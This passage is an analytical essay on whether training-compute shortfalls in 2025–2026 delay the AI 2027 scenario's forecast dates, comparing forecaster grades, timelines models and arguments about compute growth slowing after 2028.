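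The lack of a known run well above 10^27 is therefore weak evidence that none has taken place. If someone thought there was an even chance that a company had completed one by late 2026, and a 30% chance that such a run would have become public, hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to 41%. If they put the chance of it becoming public at 80%, their estimate should fall to 17%. Companies have disclosed less since GPT-4, so 30% seems closer to the truth.

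For 2025, chip counts are stronger evidence against a secret 10^27 FLOP training run than the lack of announcements is. Before that autumn, xAI's Colossus was thought to be the only single site large enough for a run of that size, and OpenAI would have needed to devote about half of its chips to one. By December, according to Lee's figures, Microsoft's Atlanta site was also large enough, so from then on a secret run was possible if a company chose to do one.

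A secret run of Agent-1's size is much less plausible. It would have needed 648,000 H100e for the eight months to February 2026, about half of OpenAI's average total compute over that period. At $2.12 per H100-hour, the middle of the price range Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, it would have cost about $8 billion. Epoch AI expected all of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, including experiments and released models, to cost about $9 billion.

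## How far the predicted dates depend on the compute assumption

The training runs of 2025 and 2026 were smaller than those in AI 2027, which might push back its predicted dates. In the forecasters' own model, the dates slip by six months to a year if growth in computing and staff slows. A smaller final training run delays them by only a few months. The dates depend much more on how fast algorithms improve and how much AI systems speed up research. Compute would matter most if the main milestones have not arrived by about 2029, when growth in spending may slow.

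### The forecasters' grades for 2025

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with events. For each numerical prediction, it calculated a pace, where 1 means the quantity moved as fast as predicted and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, or between 0.58 and 0.66 depending on how the paces were averaged. The team judged computing "mostly on pace" but made an exception for the largest training run, because its best guess was that no single run had used more compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI, however, estimates that Grok 4's did.

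Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern compute, so compute gets nearly half the weight in a plain average of them. That average is 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The team preferred to average within each category first, which counts compute once. It said that most of its uncertainty is about how capable a given amount of compute makes a model, and that it can track capabilities directly.

The table roughly reconstructs the 0.65, using the five topics the team discussed as categories. The grades for revenue and uplift come from an exchange between the forecasters and Second Thoughts, a blog that reviewed the results. The grade for the software test is calculated from the scores, and the 1.00 for compute is an assumption based on the phrase "mostly on pace".

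| Topic | Predicted | Observed | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| Length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Central path of the team's 2025 model | Slightly faster | 1.04 |
| Revenue and valuation | $18 billion a year; $500 billion in June | About $20 billion; $500 billion by October | 0.80 |
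| Uplift, the speed-up of software research due to AI | Rising to 1.9x by the end of 2026 | Estimated, not measured | 0.17 |
| Compute | Growth in stock, shares and runs | Mostly on pace | 1.00 |

The five grades average 0.64, close to the published figure, and 0.55 without compute. Giving compute seven fifteenths of the weight raises the average to 0.76, close to the published 0.75. The slower overall pace in 2025 therefore came from the other topics, while compute grew about as predicted.

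Kokotajlo told Second Thoughts that the team had overestimated uplift in April 2025, when the scenario began. Uplift then rose about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point, so its grade makes progress look very slow. With an uplift grade of 1, the average in the table would be 0.81. Lifland described the grade as progress being 17% slower than predicted, but that would mean a grade of 0.83 and an average of 0.77, well above the published range, so the grade is probably 0.17.

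*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an independent check, compared the scenario's August 2025 predictions for two benchmarks with actual scores. On OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, the prediction was 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% at the end of September, and an agent built on GPT-5 reached 70% in early October. On SWE-bench Verified, the prediction was 85%, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 82%. The post concluded that progress was weeks behind the scenario, not months.

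Commenters were less generous. AI 2027 came out in April, so a result due in August that arrived in late September took 20 to 25% longer than planned. One commenter calculated that SWE-bench scores had risen 2 points a month instead of 3, which is 33% slower. The OSWorld comparison also mixes two versions of the test, and some models scored higher on the newer version while others scored lower.

The 82% score on SWE-bench Verified came from running many attempts in parallel and choosing among them, whereas the AI Futures Project used a score of 74.5% for Opus 4.1. The choice of score and date changes the pace on this benchmark from about 0.2 to about 0.67, so a single benchmark is a weak basis for predicting dates.

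### From a pace to a date

The scenario puts the takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, as the forecasters also found.

The forecasters then re-graded their predictions, and in August 2026 AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. By then revenue was ahead of the scenario and valuations were about on trend, according to the forecasters' replies to Second Thoughts. Again dividing the scenario's elapsed time by the pace moves the start of the takeoff to between March and October 2027, and its end to between about April 2028 and March 2029.

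This arithmetic assumes that the pace of 2025 will also apply in 2027, which is doubtful. The scenario's predictions for 2025 were mostly uncontroversial, and one commenter on the October check noted that even a hardcore skeptic would probably not have expected them to be much further off. Another commenter accepted most of the story through 2026 but objected to Agent-2 nearly closing the loop on automated research in early 2027. A correct forecast of Agent-2's training compute would not answer that objection, which is about what the system can do.

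When the scenario came out, Scott Alexander also wrote on Astral Codex Ten that readers might think of it as an 80th-percentile fast case, so the forecasters expected somewhat slower progress than it describes.

### How compute enters the forecasters' model

The dates in *AI 2027* came from a separate timelines model that did not account for the compute used in experiments. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced it with a model that predicts when AI will reach two milestones: an automated coder, which could replace a company's whole coding staff, and a superhuman AI researcher, which would make all of the company's human researchers obsolete.

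Training compute enters the forecasting model through "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Doubling the training compute therefore counts the same as doubling the efficiency of the algorithms. To estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, the forecasters extrapolate the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

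Compute also affects software progress. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so in the model better software depends on both experiment compute and labor. Under the model's definition of the milestone, running the automated coders takes a further 5% of the company's compute.

With Lifland's median settings, the 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicts one in December 2031. The forecasters break down the five-year difference as follows.

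| Change from the earlier model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input | 1 year |

Compute accounts for at most two of the five years, and probably less, since one of those two years also reflects slower hiring. The largest part comes from the forecasters' lower estimate of how much AI helps researchers before it can do their coding. In most of the model's simulations, more than half of the progress toward advanced AI comes from software.

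The February grading post isolates the effect of slower growth in inputs. The forecasters first set the model's parameters so that, without any slowdown, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, the dates implied by a pace of 0.65. Adding the slowdown they expect in the growth of training compute and staff moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The start slips by about half a year and the end by about a year, because the effect of slower growth accumulates over time. The model leaves out AI's help with designing chips, and including it would shorten the takeoff.

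### What a smaller Agent-2 would cost

The same idea of effective compute gives a rough price for missing the forecast run. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, the rates Epoch AI uses, effective compute grows 15x a year. The delay from a shortfall in training compute is then

delay in years = ln(shortfall) / ln(15)

If 5 to 10% of OpenBrain's computing goes into Agent-2's final run, the run is four to eight times smaller than Dean's 2×10^28 FLOP. The delay would be six to nine months.

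That overstates the effect, because the gap between the two ways of counting already existed when the scenario began. By Dean's count, OpenAI had already used 10^27 FLOP in 2024, about five times the estimate for GPT-4.5. The models of early 2025 reached their capabilities despite that gap, so only slower growth in the final training run's compute would delay the predicted dates.

The compute used in OpenAI's largest known training run grew three- to fourfold in the 18 months between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It would have grown 6.3-fold at Dean's rate of 3.4x a year, and 11-fold on the long-run trend. Compute therefore fell short by a factor of 1.6 to 3.7, which corresponds to a delay of two to six months.

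Other assumptions can move the dates by decades. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one that controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last can shift the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight parameters and puts near-complete automation of AI research around 2032.

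Kokotajlo tried a version of this change on his own settings in December 2025. Replacing the accelerating trend with a steady exponential moved his predicted date for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034, and assuming the faster doubling time of recent models brought it back to 2030. Knowing the exact size of every training run through 2027 would not have been enough to choose among those dates.

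### The argument that compute will run out

The strongest argument for treating compute as decisive concerns the years after 2027. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, calculated that the compute of the largest training systems was growing about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55x a year. Most of that growth came from higher spending. Computing per dollar improves only about 1.4x a year, so the cost of the largest system was rising about 2.35x a year.

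Nesov put the cost of the Abilene site at $22 billion to $28 billion. If growth continued at the same rate, the largest system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought could not happen unless AI had passed important capability thresholds by then. Once spending stops rising, compute growth falls to the 1.4x a year that comes from better chips. Training systems would scale about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and repeating that increase at 1.4x a year would take until about 2050. The shortage of text would also make the later compute less useful for pretraining.

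If Nesov is right, the compute available before 2029 has little effect on whether the events in AI 2027 happen in 2027 or 2028. But compute would grow much more slowly once spending levels off, so if the algorithms are not good enough by then, a delay of one or two years could become a delay of ten.

Replies to the post argued for a milder and later slowdown. One commenter used the factors in Dean's forecast to estimate growth of 1.56x a year after the boom, from 1.3x in production and 1.2x in chip performance. Nesov answered that lower profit margins for chip makers could give a one-time saving of at most 60%, equivalent to about 2.8 of his 22 years.

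Another commenter expected progress to lag behind compute because companies take time to learn how to use larger systems. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, they expected progress to become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. They also guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed. On that guess, a compute shortfall in 2026 would barely affect research in 2027.

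Epoch AI is more optimistic about supply. Its *AI 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment, data and energy can continue to 2030, and lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why it might not. Its *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that the growth of training runs will slow from 4.8x to 3.2x a year once runs last a full year, around March 2029, with an interval from February 2028 to November 2030. That is a much milder slowdown than Nesov's. No slowdown had appeared by mid-2026, when Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year.

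### Whether experiments limit automated researchers

The early dates in AI 2027 require AI systems to speed up research greatly. Economists have a standard reason to doubt that many more researchers, human or artificial, would do this. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If research is limited by computing for experiments, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this into a forecast. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A, and that algorithms improve through experiment compute E alone. After a while the growth rates settle into a fixed relation:

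growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, β how quickly ideas get harder to find, and γ how much the time horizon lengthens for a given increase in effective compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute, C and E grow at the same rate, and the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

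They tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in compute but share their algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon across 30 data points, and 95% after they corrected for models trained on too little data for their size. The line flattened slightly at the top, and they do not consider the test decisive. It also covers only the link between training compute and capability, not the assumption that experiments are the bottleneck.

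The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending, which follows the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. It predicts that AI will first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. The date of a milestone that AI passes before 2028 would hardly change.

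In their data for 2018 to 2025, compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, with the horizon doubling every seven months. Under their proportional rule, the horizon would double about every 25 months if compute grew only 1.4x a year, as Nesov expects after the boom, and about every 19 months if it grew 1.56x a year, as in the reply to Nesov.

The result depends on leaving labor out of the equation for algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve themselves ever faster without extra computing. In an appendix they sketch a version that includes labor L, with research input equal to E^(1−α) × L^α. If α is one half and AI systems supply 100 times as much labor with the same number of chips, the research input rises tenfold, whereas in the main version it would not rise. The forecast for 2027 therefore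 depends heavily on how far labor can replace experiments, which nobody has measured well.

The AI Futures Model takes a position between the two. Automating coding helps less and less as experiments become the bottleneck, but the model also includes AI systems' "research taste", their ability to choose and interpret experiments, which gets more out of the same chips. With Lifland's median settings, improvements in taste alone do not sustain an acceleration, since each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, so the takeoff needs more computing to keep going. In 38% of simulations, improvements in taste alone are enough.

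In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding speed-up of 2x. The AI Futures Project wrote that this implies much less than a 2x speed-up for software research as a whole, because experiments are still limited by compute. In METR's randomized trial of early-2025 tools, experienced developers took longer with AI than without it.

The record since 2024 is evidence against the simple proportional rule. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, down from seven months in the older trend. OpenAI's total computing grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with the 3.3x a year that matches the older trend. Under the proportional rule, 4x growth should have doubled the horizon about every six months.

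Kokotajlo suggested that compute could still explain part of the faster progress, because the compute used for reinforcement learning grew much faster than total compute from 2024. He expected progress to slow toward its long-run rate once reinforcement learning made up most of training compute, perhaps starting around the end of 2025, but the slowdown had not appeared by April 2026.

### Faster progress without a 10^28 run

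The forecasters changed their dates substantially during 2026, but did not cite compute as the reason. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. It attributed the change to a new version of METR's test, results from new models, a shorter estimated doubling time, and a lower required time horizon, which Kokotajlo cut from three years to one after seeing Claude Opus 4.6.

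In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two more ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder needs, one from how much AI speeds up programmers, which they called their favorite, and one from revenue. They also changed their forecasting model to reflect that a company has to train an AI model before it benefits from better software. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely and gives training compute a slightly larger role.

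The largest change came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3x to 3x would be unsurprising, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the part of the speedup due to AI is five months ahead of AI 2027. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had already moved from 2031 in December 2025 to the end of 2028 in August.

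The estimate is closer to the scenario's figures than it first appears. Eighty percent of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is a speed-up of about 1.7x. AI 2027's uplift of 1.9x by the end of 2026 applies only to algorithmic progress, which is half of the scenario's total, so overall progress would be about 1.45 times its normal speed. An overall speed-up of 1.7x would require algorithmic research to go about 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI.

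Others were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed with the direction of the updates but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. The forecast also depends on companies going as fast as they can, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 for reasons unrelated to chip supply.

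These developments are good evidence that the progress of 2026 did not require a confirmed run of 10^28 FLOP. AI 2027 doesn't rely on ever larger runs either, since most of its gains in 2027 come from better algorithms. But Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 was nearly four times as high as a year earlier. The company might have needed most of that extra computing for the experiments behind its faster progress, even if none of it went into one enormous model.

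The slower pace of 2025 does not show whether the decisive factor is the size of the largest training run or algorithms and automated research, because either view can explain it. The largest run hardly grew that year, and the uplift estimate was lower than the forecasters had assumed. The uplift explanation is weaker than it sounds, because the team revised its estimate of early-2025 uplift after publishing the scenario, and nobody observed uplift directly.

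The table compares three versions of the dispute with the record.

| What limits progress | Pace it implies for 2025 | Pace it implies for 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest run | Slow, since runs hardly grew | Slow until Astra in September | Poor for 2026 |
| Total computing, including experiments | About as forecast | As forecast or faster | Good for 2026, poor for 2025 |
| Algorithms and help from AI | Slow, given low uplift | Faster as uplift rises | Good for both, but uplift is an estimate |

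Total computing fits the data better if its effects are delayed, as the reply to Nesov suggested, because chips added in 2025 would then have contributed to progress in 2026. That lag also makes the dispute hard to settle. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing grew while their AI systems became more useful to researchers, so we cannot separate the two effects using the data. To do that, we would need a period in which growth in computing slows while AI systems keep getting better at research, and neither Nesov nor Epoch AI expects that growth to slow much before 2028.
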